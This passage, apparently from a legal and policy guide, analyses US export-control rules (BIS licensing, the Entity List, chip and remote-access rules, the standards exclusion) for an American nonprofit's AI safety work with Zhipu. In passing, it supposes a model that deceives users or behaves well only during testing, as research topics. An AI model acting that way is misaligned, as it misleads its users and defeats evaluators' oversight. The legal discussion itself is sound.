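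An approved license usually lasts four years and often has conditions. BIS might let the nonprofit send the prompts only to named Zhipu engineers, forbid the engineers to share them, and require a report on how they used them.

If BIS plans to refuse, it first sends a letter explaining why, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. After a final denial, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the head of BIS. A lawsuit would have little chance of success, because Congress exempted these decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

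### Review policies for Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

A review policy sets the starting point for officials' decision on a license application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. Some destinations and uses are subject to a policy of denial, which gives applicants almost no opportunity to argue for an exception.

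Zhipu's entry sets a presumption of denial, and the Beijing Academy probably faces the same policy. A 2025 announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the policy for listed organizations as "generally a presumption of denial", although each entry sets its own terms.

Listed companies sometimes receive licensed goods. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses for suppliers to Huawei, worth about $61 billion, and 188 for suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC, worth about $42 billion, according to documents that a congressional committee released. But those companies' entries allowed case-by-case review of some less advanced items, and Zhipu's does not. The nonprofit would therefore have to persuade officials to make an exception for the prompts.

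The nonprofit could reasonably argue that the prompts expose a weakness criminals could use against anyone, and that fixing it does little for the Chinese military. Officials might answer that the same prompts would show Zhipu how American models fail, or that Zhipu's engineers could find similar ones themselves. The nonprofit should address both objections in its letter.

### Why license exceptions don't help

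A partner on the Entity List can rarely use a license exception. BIS's *Part 740* defines an exception as permission to export despite General Prohibitions One, Two, Three or Eight, which cover matters such as an item's classification and destination. The Entity List requirement falls under General Prohibition Five, which covers end users and end uses, so an exception doesn't ordinarily remove it.

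The exception for governments and international organizations covers the American government, certain cooperating governments, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nonprofit might be able to use it to send a controlled item to a British government laboratory. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy are neither cooperating governments nor organizations the exception names, so it wouldn't cover them even in a joint project with the British laboratory.

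### Penalties for exporting without a license

A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and can ban the offender from exporting. BIS doesn't have to prove intent in a civil case. A script that the nonprofit gives away has no sale price, so the limit would normally be the $375,000 figure, but BIS could count each unlicensed email as a separate violation.

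BIS's recent cases involve large companies:

- **Applied Materials** agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking machines worth $126 million to a listed Chinese company. It had shipped them through South Korea for assembly and wrongly concluded that this took them outside the license requirement.
- **Bosch** agreed to pay $36 million over sensors and software that it supplied to Huawei, about half the value of the sales. The German company had reported itself, and its products were made abroad.
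- **Cadence**, which makes chip-design software, paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. Among other things, BIS found that it had reason to know that one customer was an alias for a listed military university.

The Cadence case is probably the most useful for researchers, because the company transferred software and technology as well as hardware, and the customer's name didn't match the list. Researchers should ask the same questions about a collaborator who uses a personal email address and an unfamiliar company name. If the nonprofit finds that it has sent something by mistake, it should consider telling BIS before BIS finds out, since Bosch received credit for doing so.

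### Selling chips to China

The exclusions for published material and fundamental research don't cover hardware, so a buyer's plan to use a chip for research or publish the results doesn't make the chip exempt.

The license requirement for sending advanced chips to China also applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are located. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed this, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is BIS's name for a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

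In January 2026, BIS made some chip exports to China easier. It moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains, but only for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The conditions appear in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

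- **Volume:** China and Macau may receive no more than half the total processing power of that chip model that the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, the limit would be 300,000.
- **American supply:** The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips there before export. It can test a sample from each batch.
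- **Customers:** The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there.
- **Listed users:** No organization on the Entity List may take part in the transaction or use the chips remotely.

The laboratory checks the chips' performance but not how they are used. An application without the required certification is again reviewed under a presumption of denial, so the January rule does not help Zhipu.

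The conditions also restrict what Zhipu can receive from other Chinese companies. A cloud company that rents out the approved chips may not give a listed organization remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them. Unless BIS agrees, it also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users that the application didn't disclose. If an unlisted Chinese laboratory trained a model on licensed H200s rented from a cloud company, these terms could prevent that company from letting Zhipu's safety team query the model. BIS is restricting access to a model here, which it did not do in its older opinions.

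### Renting out computing power

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers grew quickly in Southeast Asia as controls on sales to China tightened, and rented computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's older opinions on computing services seemed to allow this.

After the October 2023 chip rules, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised BIS against restricting such rentals. It argued that few Chinese companies were likely to need them, and that restrictions would encourage foreign substitutes and make Chinese AI work harder for Americans to observe. The growth in Southeast Asia has since weakened the first argument. The point about observation is still good, because an American host can learn something about jobs on its own machines but nothing about jobs on Huawei chips in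 Beijing.

In May 2025, a BIS policy statement warned that supplying chips or services to a data center that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a foreign company that trained models for Chinese companies could itself end up on the Entity List if the models could support such uses. BIS also warns suppliers not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid information that would show they need a license.

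Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the license requirement for foreign data centers applies if the supplier knows that a center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or the other restricted places. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

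Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites operate as one. WilmerHale explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS reviews these applications case by case. No license exception applies unless BIS creates one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

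Suppliers have to ask who a data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't answer, that is a warning sign, and unless it is resolved, the supplier is presumed to know about a restricted use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule, which also covers computing power that goes to a customer outside China who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

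To reduce smuggling, the same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The nonprofit could therefore put its own server in Singapore without a license under this part of the rule, but it would still have to follow the restrictions on Chinese users.

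BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023, the rules have required a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads this to include a data center where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, which seems right because those claims conflict with BIS's earlier published advice. A court might not let BIS punish companies for relying on that advice, but it would be risky to plan a new project on that assumption.

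### Lending computing time to Zhipu

Suppose the nonprofit has 64 H200s and wants to lend them to Zhipu for a month so that Zhipu's researchers can study why a model deceives its users. The chips have a combined TPP of about a million, or one-twelfth of the new threshold. Whether the loan needs a license depends mostly on where the chips are.

| Where the chips are | Is a license needed for the computing time? |
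|---|---|
| The nonprofit's office in the United States | Apparently not, unless the nonprofit knows of a prohibited use or BIS tells it to apply |
| A large data center abroad | Yes, if Chinese-headquartered customers together would have more than 12 million TPP there |
| A small cluster abroad, supplied mainly for Zhipu's use | Yes, on BIS's reading, whatever its size |
| A data center in China with chips approved under the January rule | The conditions of the chip license bar Zhipu |

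The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover the chips in the first row, which stay in California. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not completely reverse it. Renting out a server in California therefore still appears to be a service outside the EAR, even when the customer is Zhipu. The ban on supporting military intelligence still applies, and BIS could send the nonprofit an is-informed letter under that ban.

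This covers only the use of the chips. If Zhipu's researchers retrain a model in California and download the new weights, the nonprofit probably needs a license to export those weights and any private test software the researchers copy. The nonprofit could block downloads and show the researchers only scores and charts, although even those could reveal technology if they exposed details of an unpublished method.

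For a large data center abroad, the rule counts all Chinese-headquartered customers together, so a loan of 64 chips could push the data center over the threshold if it already rents 700 to other such customers. The nonprofit would have to ask the operator about those customers, and the operator might prefer to turn the project away.

### What the application would have to show

If the project did need a license, BIS has no special form for safety research. The regulations in force in August 2026 required applications for AI chips to state their total TPP, according to CustomsMobile. Beyond that, the nonprofit would have to work out what would persuade officials to make an exception. A serious application would probably cover:

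- the full legal names and addresses of the Zhipu companies involved, their owners, and everyone who would have an account
- the number and type of chips, where they are, and how many hours Zhipu could use them
- each experiment, with the model, data and code it would use and the result it was meant to produce
- every file that Zhipu could take away
- evidence that the work wouldn't help the Chinese military
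- how the nonprofit would monitor the jobs, and who could stop them
- what American users would gain, and why the nonprofit couldn't run the experiments itself

The last point is the hardest to answer. Officials will reasonably ask why Zhipu needs direct access if the nonprofit has the chips, the staff and a copy of Zhipu's open model. A good answer might be that the study needs an unreleased model that Zhipu won't hand over. But then Zhipu would have to upload the model to an American server, which it may be just as reluctant to do.

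### Why safety work looks like training

Even an honest application faces the technical problem that safety experiments and ordinary AI development use the same chips in much the same way. To make a model more honest, researchers show it examples or reward certain answers, then adjust its weights. They use the same method, with different examples and rewards, to make it better at hacking. The two jobs could use identical software, draw the same power and take the same time.

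Tests that don't change the weights are easier to recognize, because running a model usually involves less communication between chips than training it. But these tests can still help a developer improve the model. If Zhipu tested a model on 10,000 hacking problems to measure the danger and saved the successful answers, it could train its next model on those answers.

A limit on computing power helps with only part of this. If each of the 64 chips performs about 10^15 operations per second and the job uses 40 percent of that, a month's work comes to around 6.6 × 10^22 operations. That is about 1/1,500 of the 10^26 in the repealed control on model weights, so Zhipu couldn't use the loan to train a leading model from scratch. It could easily use the chips to retrain an existing model, which takes far less computing power. A cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful safety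 experiments.

To tell the difference, the nonprofit would have to read the code, check the training data and control what leaves the server. Logs of how heavily the chips were used wouldn't be enough. That is much of the work of running the experiments, so the nonprofit might as well run them all itself. Zhipu's researchers could propose the studies and read the published results, as with tests of a closed American model.

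## Taking part in standards work with listed companies

The last of the nonprofit's six plans is to draft a test standard with Zhipu. A technical standard sets common rules so that products work together or laboratories get comparable test results. Companies usually write standards in committees, where a listed company's engineers may discuss unpublished details with American competitors.

The EAR has an exclusion for standards work. It appears to be the only provision BIS wrote specifically to let Americans do joint technical work with listed organizations. The exclusion lets the nonprofit send Zhipu some private test software that would otherwise need a license.

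### How the exclusion grew

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, while Huawei and American companies were working together on 5G mobile network standards. Six days later it issued a temporary general license that let the American companies keep contributing where necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognized standards body. The license didn't cover other standards, and companies had to plan around its expiry date, which BIS eventually moved to August 13, 2020.

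According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the July 2024 rule that created the current exclusion, BIS replaced the license with a standing rule in June 2020. The 2020 rule allowed companies to release certain low-level technology and software to Huawei and its listed affiliates in any "standards organization", a term BIS defined using White House guidance.

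But the rule covered only Huawei, and other listed companies also sat on these committees. Participants often didn't know who their colleagues worked for, so American companies couldn't easily tell whether another listed company was taking part, and some stopped sharing information. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to meet, because its export controls made meetings less open than they should have been under the White House guidance.

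In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to every organization listed under § 744.11, the general provision for those that act against American national security or foreign policy interests. It also stopped defining the organization and defined the activity instead. This was still too narrow in several ways:

- Since June 2020, BIS had listed more than 400 organizations under other provisions, and the permission didn't cover them. It didn't cover military users who were not on the Entity List either.
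- It applied only to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", although governments sometimes turn voluntary standards into law.
- It seemed to end when a standard came out, which is when most testing of products against the standard begins.

BIS fixed these problems on July 18, 2024, by moving the provision to § 734.10, among the rules on what the EAR doesn't cover. The 2022 version had lifted one license requirement from items that the EAR still covered, so other requirements could apply. Under the 2024 version, the EAR doesn't cover a qualifying release, so it doesn't matter whether the recipient is on the Entity List, is a military user, or falls under another end-user rule in part 744.

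BIS also deleted the words about mandatory compliance and added work on standards that are already published. Its example was the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency in which both the American and Russian aviation authorities take part. BIS had concluded that losing influence over standards was a greater danger than sharing low-level technology.

### Changes since July 2024

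In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some spacecraft software and technology to the exclusion. According to its *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), these items are crucial to flight safety when spacecraft service or assemble other equipment in orbit. BIS left out more sensitive technology for remote sensing and radiation-hardened chips.

That change is a useful precedent for AI. BIS extended the exclusion to items that the control list restricts for more than anti-terrorism reasons, and justified this partly on safety grounds. It has not added anything similar for AI.

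The July 2024 rule is an interim final rule, and BIS does not appear to have made it final. Comments closed in September 2024, and the text that BIS published in April 2026 shows no amendment after the spacecraft change. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) doesn't list a standards rule among its agenda highlights, although some entries have vague titles such as "Revisions to the EAR". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 agenda summary, doesn't mention one either.

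The spacecraft items may change sooner. A July 2026 list from OIRA, the White House office that reviews new regulations, included a space rule with the same identification number as the October 2024 one. The November 2026 rule on remote access also amended part 734, which contains the standards exclusion, so the nonprofit should read the current text before relying on the exclusion.

The export-control statute lets BIS change its rules without asking for comments first, so BIS could narrow the exclusion partway through a multi-year standards project.

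### The two-part test

The wording appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*. A standard is any document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for products or related processes. A standards-related activity includes developing or revising a standard, as well as "interpreting, implementing or otherwise maintaining or applying" it. Technology or software that someone releases for such an activity "is not subject to the EAR" if it passes both parts of a test:

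1. The item must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or among the cryptography and spacecraft items that the section names.
2. The activity must be for a published standard, or must occur "with the intent that the resulting standard will be 'published.'"

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, helpfully treats the purpose of the release as a separate condition in *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*. If the nonprofit sends Zhipu an EAR99 file for a purpose other than standards work, the exclusion doesn't apply, even if both belong to the same committee.

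Most software for testing AI models is probably EAR99 and would pass the first part. The cryptography items could matter if a test encrypts its questions or the models' answers. Confidential design details of an advanced AI chip would fail, because BIS controls that technology for other reasons. A committee writing a standard for chips that report their own location couldn't use the exclusion to share those design details with Zhipu, even if it planned to publish the standard. It also couldn't use the exclusion to lend Zhipu a chip to experiment with, because the exclusion covers only technology and software.

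The second part requires only the standard to be published. The nonprofit can therefore show a committee an unpublished method and keep some of the details secret afterwards, as long as the purpose of sharing them is to help write a public standard. The exclusions for published material and fundamental research don't allow this.

### Standards that cost money or require membership

Many standards bodies sell their standards, and some give them only to members. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that such a standard can still count as published if any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. Standards from a group that admits companies by invitation only would probably not qualify.

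It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if members have to keep the standard confidential. One commenter asked BIS to accept standards with confidentiality terms, but BIS's answer dealt only with cost and membership. If anyone can join but members can't show the standard to outsiders, the nonprofit should ask BIS or a lawyer before relying on the exclusion.

Copyright raised a similar worry, because almost all standards carry copyright notices. A commenter asked BIS to change its definition of published material, and BIS replied that the new exclusion made this unnecessary. That answer is somewhat circular, because the exclusion depends on the word "published". But BIS clearly meant to cover copyrighted standards, and it doesn't treat copyright as a restriction elsewhere, so the risk is probably small.

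### Testing products against a standard

The definition of a standards-related activity expressly includes conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets a standard. BIS also confirmed that the exclusion can cover an independent certifier that doesn't belong to the organization that published the standard. An American laboratory could therefore send Zhipu private EAR99 software for checking a model against a published standard.

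One commenter described "plugfests", where competing companies connect unreleased products and find out why they don't work together. Two companies at a time exchange the technical details they need, in confidence. BIS said it agreed with most of the comments on this topic but didn't mention plugfests in its reply. A plugfest for a published standard should still qualify, because the companies are implementing the standard and the rule doesn't require them to publish what they tell each other.

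The same reasoning would apply to AI agents from different companies that use a common standard to exchange messages. If an American company's agent couldn't read messages from Zhipu's agent, the two companies could share the error logs and the code that handles the messages. They couldn't use the exclusion to discuss how they trained the agents, unless the fault depended on the training.

### Applying the test to AI work

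BIS has not published answers specifically about AI standards, so the table below applies the general test to cases where Zhipu is the recipient and the material isn't already public.

| What the nonprofit or a developer shares | Does the exclusion apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A draft method for measuring dangerous capabilities | Probably, if the group plans to publish the standard | Details that the control list restricts, such as how to make certain pathogens |
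| A reference data set for checking that test software scores answers correctly | Probably, if the group needs it to write or apply the standard | Extra data that would mainly help Zhipu train a model |
| Software and error reports in an interoperability trial | Probably, if the trial is for a published or planned standard | Controlled technology, or a trial of one company's private system |
| Advice on training, given in a side conversation | Usually not | A real need for the advice in the standard |
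| Closed model weights | Doubtful | A standard that could not work without sharing them |
| Technical material for a private industry code | No | A plan to publish the code |

If five AI companies wrote a private industry code on how to test models before release, and only they could read it, the exclusion wouldn't cover the technical material they exchanged to write it, even if the code made their models safer. If they planned to publish the code but keep a technical annex secret, the exclusion could cover material they needed for the public part. Material they used only for the annex would need another legal basis.

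Participants can easily misjudge side conversations. Commenters asked BIS to include general discussion of industry trends and emerging issues in the definition, but BIS didn't. The omission usually doesn't matter, because talk about trends rarely contains "technology" as the EAR defines it.

The risk is greater if a Zhipu engineer asks over dinner how the nonprofit trained a model to be more honest. A committee writing a standard for measuring honesty may need to know how the test works, but it probably doesn't need an unpublished training recipe. The nonprofit should decline to explain the recipe, or raise it in the meeting if the draft depends on it. Privately warning Zhipu about a new jailbreak also isn't standards work just because the two organizations sit on the same committee.

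### How one benchmark can pass or fail

Suppose the nonprofit has 500 tasks that measure how well a model can hack, along with software to run and score them. It wants Zhipu to check whether the scores are reliable. It plans to keep the tasks and the software private.

If the nonprofit emails the files to Zhipu as part of a research project, it needs a license for the software, and perhaps for the tasks too, because it doesn't intend to publish them.

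Now suppose the nonprofit, Zhipu and several other organizations are writing a standard for measuring hacking ability. They intend to publish it next year and need to know whether different laboratories get the same scores when they follow the draft. The nonprofit sends Zhipu the same files for that purpose. If the files are EAR99, they appear to pass both parts of the test, and no license is required. Some hacking tools are on the control list for national security reasons, so the nonprofit would first have to check what the tasks contain.

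Zhipu receives the same files in both cases and could misuse them in the same way, for example by training its next model on the tasks. The exclusion depends on why the nonprofit shares the files, not on how much damage they could do. It doesn't require Zhipu to delete the files afterwards or to limit how it uses them. The nonprofit could ask Zhipu to agree to both in a contract, or send only 50 tasks and keep the rest for later tests.

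Because the result depends on purpose, the nonprofit should keep evidence that the standard is real, such as a written scope, successive drafts, a publication plan, and a short note on why the group needed each file. The nonprofit would risk the usual penalties if it described an ordinary research exchange as standards work to avoid applying for a license.

The text doesn't require a recognized standards body, since BIS dropped its definition of a standards organization in 2022. The nonprofit and Zhipu could therefore draft a standard on their own and post it on a public website. That would probably attract more suspicion than a project in an established committee, where other members can see whether the work is serious. They could start by publishing a short proposal and inviting other laboratories to join.

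If the group abandons the standard before publishing it, the files that the nonprofit sent while it intended to publish should remain outside the EAR, because the test concerns intent during the activity. This is an inference from the wording. Once the group abandons the standard, the nonprofit would need another legal basis for sending anything more.

### Could closed model weights qualify?

BIS wrote the July 2024 rule six months before it added closed model weights to the control list. That entry controlled the most powerful closed weights for regional stability, which would have kept them out of the exclusion. BIS has since repealed the entry, and if those weights are now EAR99, they pass the first part of the test.

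BIS probably didn't intend this. It justified the exclusion by saying that it released only "low-level technology", which is a poor description of a leading American model. But that phrase appears in BIS's explanation, not in the regulation.

The purpose requirement is a bigger obstacle. A committee can try out a draft test by running it on the developer's servers and sharing the scores, so it's hard to think of an AI standard that would require Zhipu to have a copy of an American competitor's weights. A developer that sent the weights anyway would be relying on an untested argument to share one of its most valuable assets.

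BIS could also close the gap quickly by placing weights in the EAR's series of temporary entries, which is for items that BIS wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. The weights would then no longer be EAR99 and would ordinarily fail the first part of the test.

### Where AI standards are written

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in three organizations:

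- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, so the nonprofit would take part through the American one and Zhipu through the Chinese one.
- **IEEE**, the engineering body that wrongly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers in 2019, also writes AI standards. Individual engineers can join many of its working groups.
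- **The International Telecommunication Union (ITU)** is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments are its members, and companies and universities can take part too.

The exclusion works the same way in ISO, the IEC and the ITU. ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards, as IEEE does, while the ITU offers most of its standards free. BIS's answer on payment suggests that standards can count as published whether they are sold or free. A committee may restrict access to its drafts, because the test is whether the group will publish the finished standard.

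### What sanctions law still forbids

The standards exclusion affects only the EAR. BIS states in its regulations that its decisions about what the EAR covers don't change other agencies' rules. Arms technology that the State Department controls can still need that department's approval, and Treasury sanctions still apply.

Zhipu's Entity List entry doesn't trigger OFAC sanctions, but they would apply if an employee of a Specially Designated National (SDN) joined the committee. Rewriting the SDN's technical proposal, training its staff to run the test or certifying its model could each be a prohibited service, even if the nonprofit used only EAR99 material.

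Presenting a finished standard to a whole committee is less risky than helping one member improve a draft. OFAC's 2024 condition for sanctioned conference speakers was that nobody give them technical assistance. That condition would be hard to meet in a standards committee, where members spend much of their time correcting each other's technical work.

Sanctions on whole countries can also cause problems, especially at the ITU, where Iran is a member. An American who helps an Iranian delegate with a proposal may need permission from the Treasury, even if the EAR exclusion covers the software they discuss.

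The ban on supporting military intelligence is harder to interpret. BIS said the exclusion applies to technology and software for all end users in part 744, which includes military-intelligence organizations. But the exclusion may not lift the separate ban on supporting them, so test software sent to such an organization might be outside the EAR while advice on using it is still prohibited.

The nonprofit should therefore ask for a list of participants before joining a committee, and check the list again when members change. It should look for SDNs, people from embargoed countries and military-intelligence organizations. If it finds any, it should get legal advice before the meeting, because it may have to stay out of discussions of those members' proposals.

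## Whether restrictions hand standards to rival bodies

BIS wrote the standards exclusion because it thought export controls were costing Americans their influence over international standards. Supporters of an exemption for AI safety work could make a similar case. The argument has four premises:

- Legal risk makes American companies leave standards committees or stay silent in them.
- Other participants gain the influence that the Americans lose.
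- The resulting standards favor America's rivals.
- This does more harm than sharing low-level technology with listed organizations.

There is good evidence that the rules made companies cautious. The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker, and very little of it concerns AI.

### What BIS relied on

In its July 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS concluded that the security threat from giving up leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of limited releases to listed organizations. The public evidence consisted mainly of nine comments on the narrower 2022 rule. Six commenters said export controls were still discouraging American participation, five warned of security risks, and four complained about compliance work. One commenter expected its organization's lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organization might attend. Another said standards bodies would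 have to separate their standards work from everything else and monitor members' communications. But one commenter said the 2022 rule had made compliance easier.

One of the security warnings applies well to AI. The commenter said that information about flaws in hardware and software needs to flow both ways. If listed companies can't take part, they may keep flaws they find to themselves while writing competing standards. For example, a Zhipu engineer might notice that a draft test misses a model that behaves well only during testing. If Zhipu isn't in the group, the other members may never find out.

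BIS also consulted other agencies and had been talking to companies since 2019, so it had more information than the nine comments provided. But the rule includes no count of the companies that withdrew and no example of a standard that was worse because they did.

Companies' comments are good evidence of their own caution. If a company's lawyers tell its engineers not to attend a standards meeting, the company has no say there, even if the lawyers have misread the law. But companies can't say much about what happened at meetings they missed. These commenters also had a reason to stress the harm, because most of them wanted BIS to broaden the permission. Companies that were happy with the 2022 rule had less reason to comment.

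Another reason the first warnings are hard to check is that BIS allowed some standards work to continue. *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019) reports that more than two dozen American standards groups asked the Commerce Department in June 2019 to exempt their work. The head of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, predicted a "devastating effect" on American competitiveness if Americans gave up their leadership roles. That prediction was never fully tested, because BIS had already issued its temporary license for 5G work and replaced it with a standing rule a year later.

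### Did legal risk drive Americans away?

CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* says that some American companies limited or gave up participation in standards bodies because they feared breaking export rules by accident. Avoiding Huawei would have meant missing many meetings, since the US Commerce Department described the company's participation in these bodies as "pervasive".

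However, the longer decline in American leadership at ISO began in about 2015, four years before BIS listed Huawei. Barrett (2024) shows this in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* by counting the people and national bodies that lead ISO's committees and working groups. The German and British totals fell too, so American export controls are unlikely to be the main cause.

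Cost is another likely cause. Engineers need time off and travel money to attend meetings for years, and both Barrett and ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, recommend tax credits for companies that send them. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) reports that some American companies also left the ITU's standards arm because of the quality of its work. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit, which produces many weak proposals and slows the work for everyone. Changing the EAR would not fix either problem.

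Counts of leadership posts could also miss the harm that BIS described, because an engineer can keep a committee seat but stop sharing technical information. No public study appears to have measured how often this happens, or whether Americans became more active after the 2024 rule removed much of the legal risk.

### Who gained influence

*Who steps into the void?*, a Wharton School paper by Chen, is the most direct study of what happens when sanctions disrupt a standards body. It follows 67 companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP, the group that writes mobile network standards, during the American sanctions on Huawei. These companies were outside the relationship that the sanctions disrupted. They gained influence if their technology could replace that of either side or if they could act as go-betweens.

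This supports the idea that others step in, but they need not be America's rivals. A Finnish or South Korean company could replace an American one as easily as a Chinese company could. American allies have also gained committee secretariats at ISO over the longer term. According to *Participation in ISO*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, Japan went from 35 secretariats in 2000 to 81 in 2021, and South Korea from none to 20. The American total fell from 139 to 98, apparently over the same period.

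China has still gained more than anyone else. The table uses Barrett's figures. The last one comes from data on almost 50,000 contributions to ITU standards, which Klotz collected for *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* (2023).

| Measure | Change | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leadership posts at ISO | 21 in 1998, 373 in 2023 | Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of all posts |
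| ISO committees in which China participates | 465 in 2005, 763 in 2024 | Joining a committee doesn't show how much a delegation contributes |
| Chinese committee secretariats at the IEC | 6 in 2012, 15 in 2024 | Germany had 38 and the United States 27 in 2024 |
| Chinese companies' share of contributions to ITU standards | 4 percent in 2002, 55 percent in 2021 | Contributions are proposals, and China has subsidized companies for submitting them |

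Much of this growth came before the restrictions on Huawei. Barrett also finds that China has fewer leadership posts than its output of patents and scientific articles would suggest, so its rise at ISO and the IEC largely reflects its growing economy and research.

Figures by country can hide who a participant works for. Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, belongs to an ITU study group as an American participant, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). Conversely, Barrett points out that one American company could pay for experts who represent six countries.

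5G remained a single global standard despite the dispute over Huawei. In 2021 an official of the mobile industry's trade association said that Chinese participation was still growing and a split was unlikely (South China Morning Post, *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, RCR Wireless reported that companies on American blacklists were still contributing to shared standards.

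Research partnerships suffered more. *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation* (2026) finds that a typical increase in political division (one standard deviation) made collaboration between American and Chinese inventors 2.1 percentage points less likely, a drop of about a quarter from the average. This finding concerns work on inventions rather than standards.

### AI committees and the Shanghai organization

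The United States still has a strong formal position in AI standards. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. But running a committee is different from writing its standards, and there appears to be no published count of which countries' proposals ended up in SC 42's texts. Barrett says measuring a country's influence would probably require data on votes or submission rates that are not public. Published data therefore can't show whether export controls have changed any AI standard.

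China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42. It works on risk management, trustworthiness and governance as well as basic technical standards, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended its December 2025 meeting. Other countries have national committees too, and China would want one even if every American company attended SC 42. The exclusion can help Americans influence the international standards that China may adopt, but it can't give them a seat on a Chinese national committee.

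China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the founding members, who signed in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, include Russia, Brazil and 10 African countries.

Under the agreement, the World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent organization of governments that promotes cooperation and global governance and tries to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes similar aims, and neither account mentions writing technical standards.

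A standards committee might specify how many times a laboratory must repeat a test for deception and how to report the score, while an organization that coordinates policy might persuade its members to require the test by law. An American company's departure from SC 42 doesn't create a vacancy in the Shanghai organization, because the members there are governments.

The Shanghai organization could still affect standards if its members agreed to use Chinese standards in their laws or government purchasing. American companies would then have to meet them to sell AI in those countries. But such an agreement would be mainly a matter of diplomacy, and letting an American nonprofit send Zhipu a test file would do little to prevent it. Quartz (2026) describes the organization as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 members, which suggests the two governments are competing for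 partners as well as over technical details.

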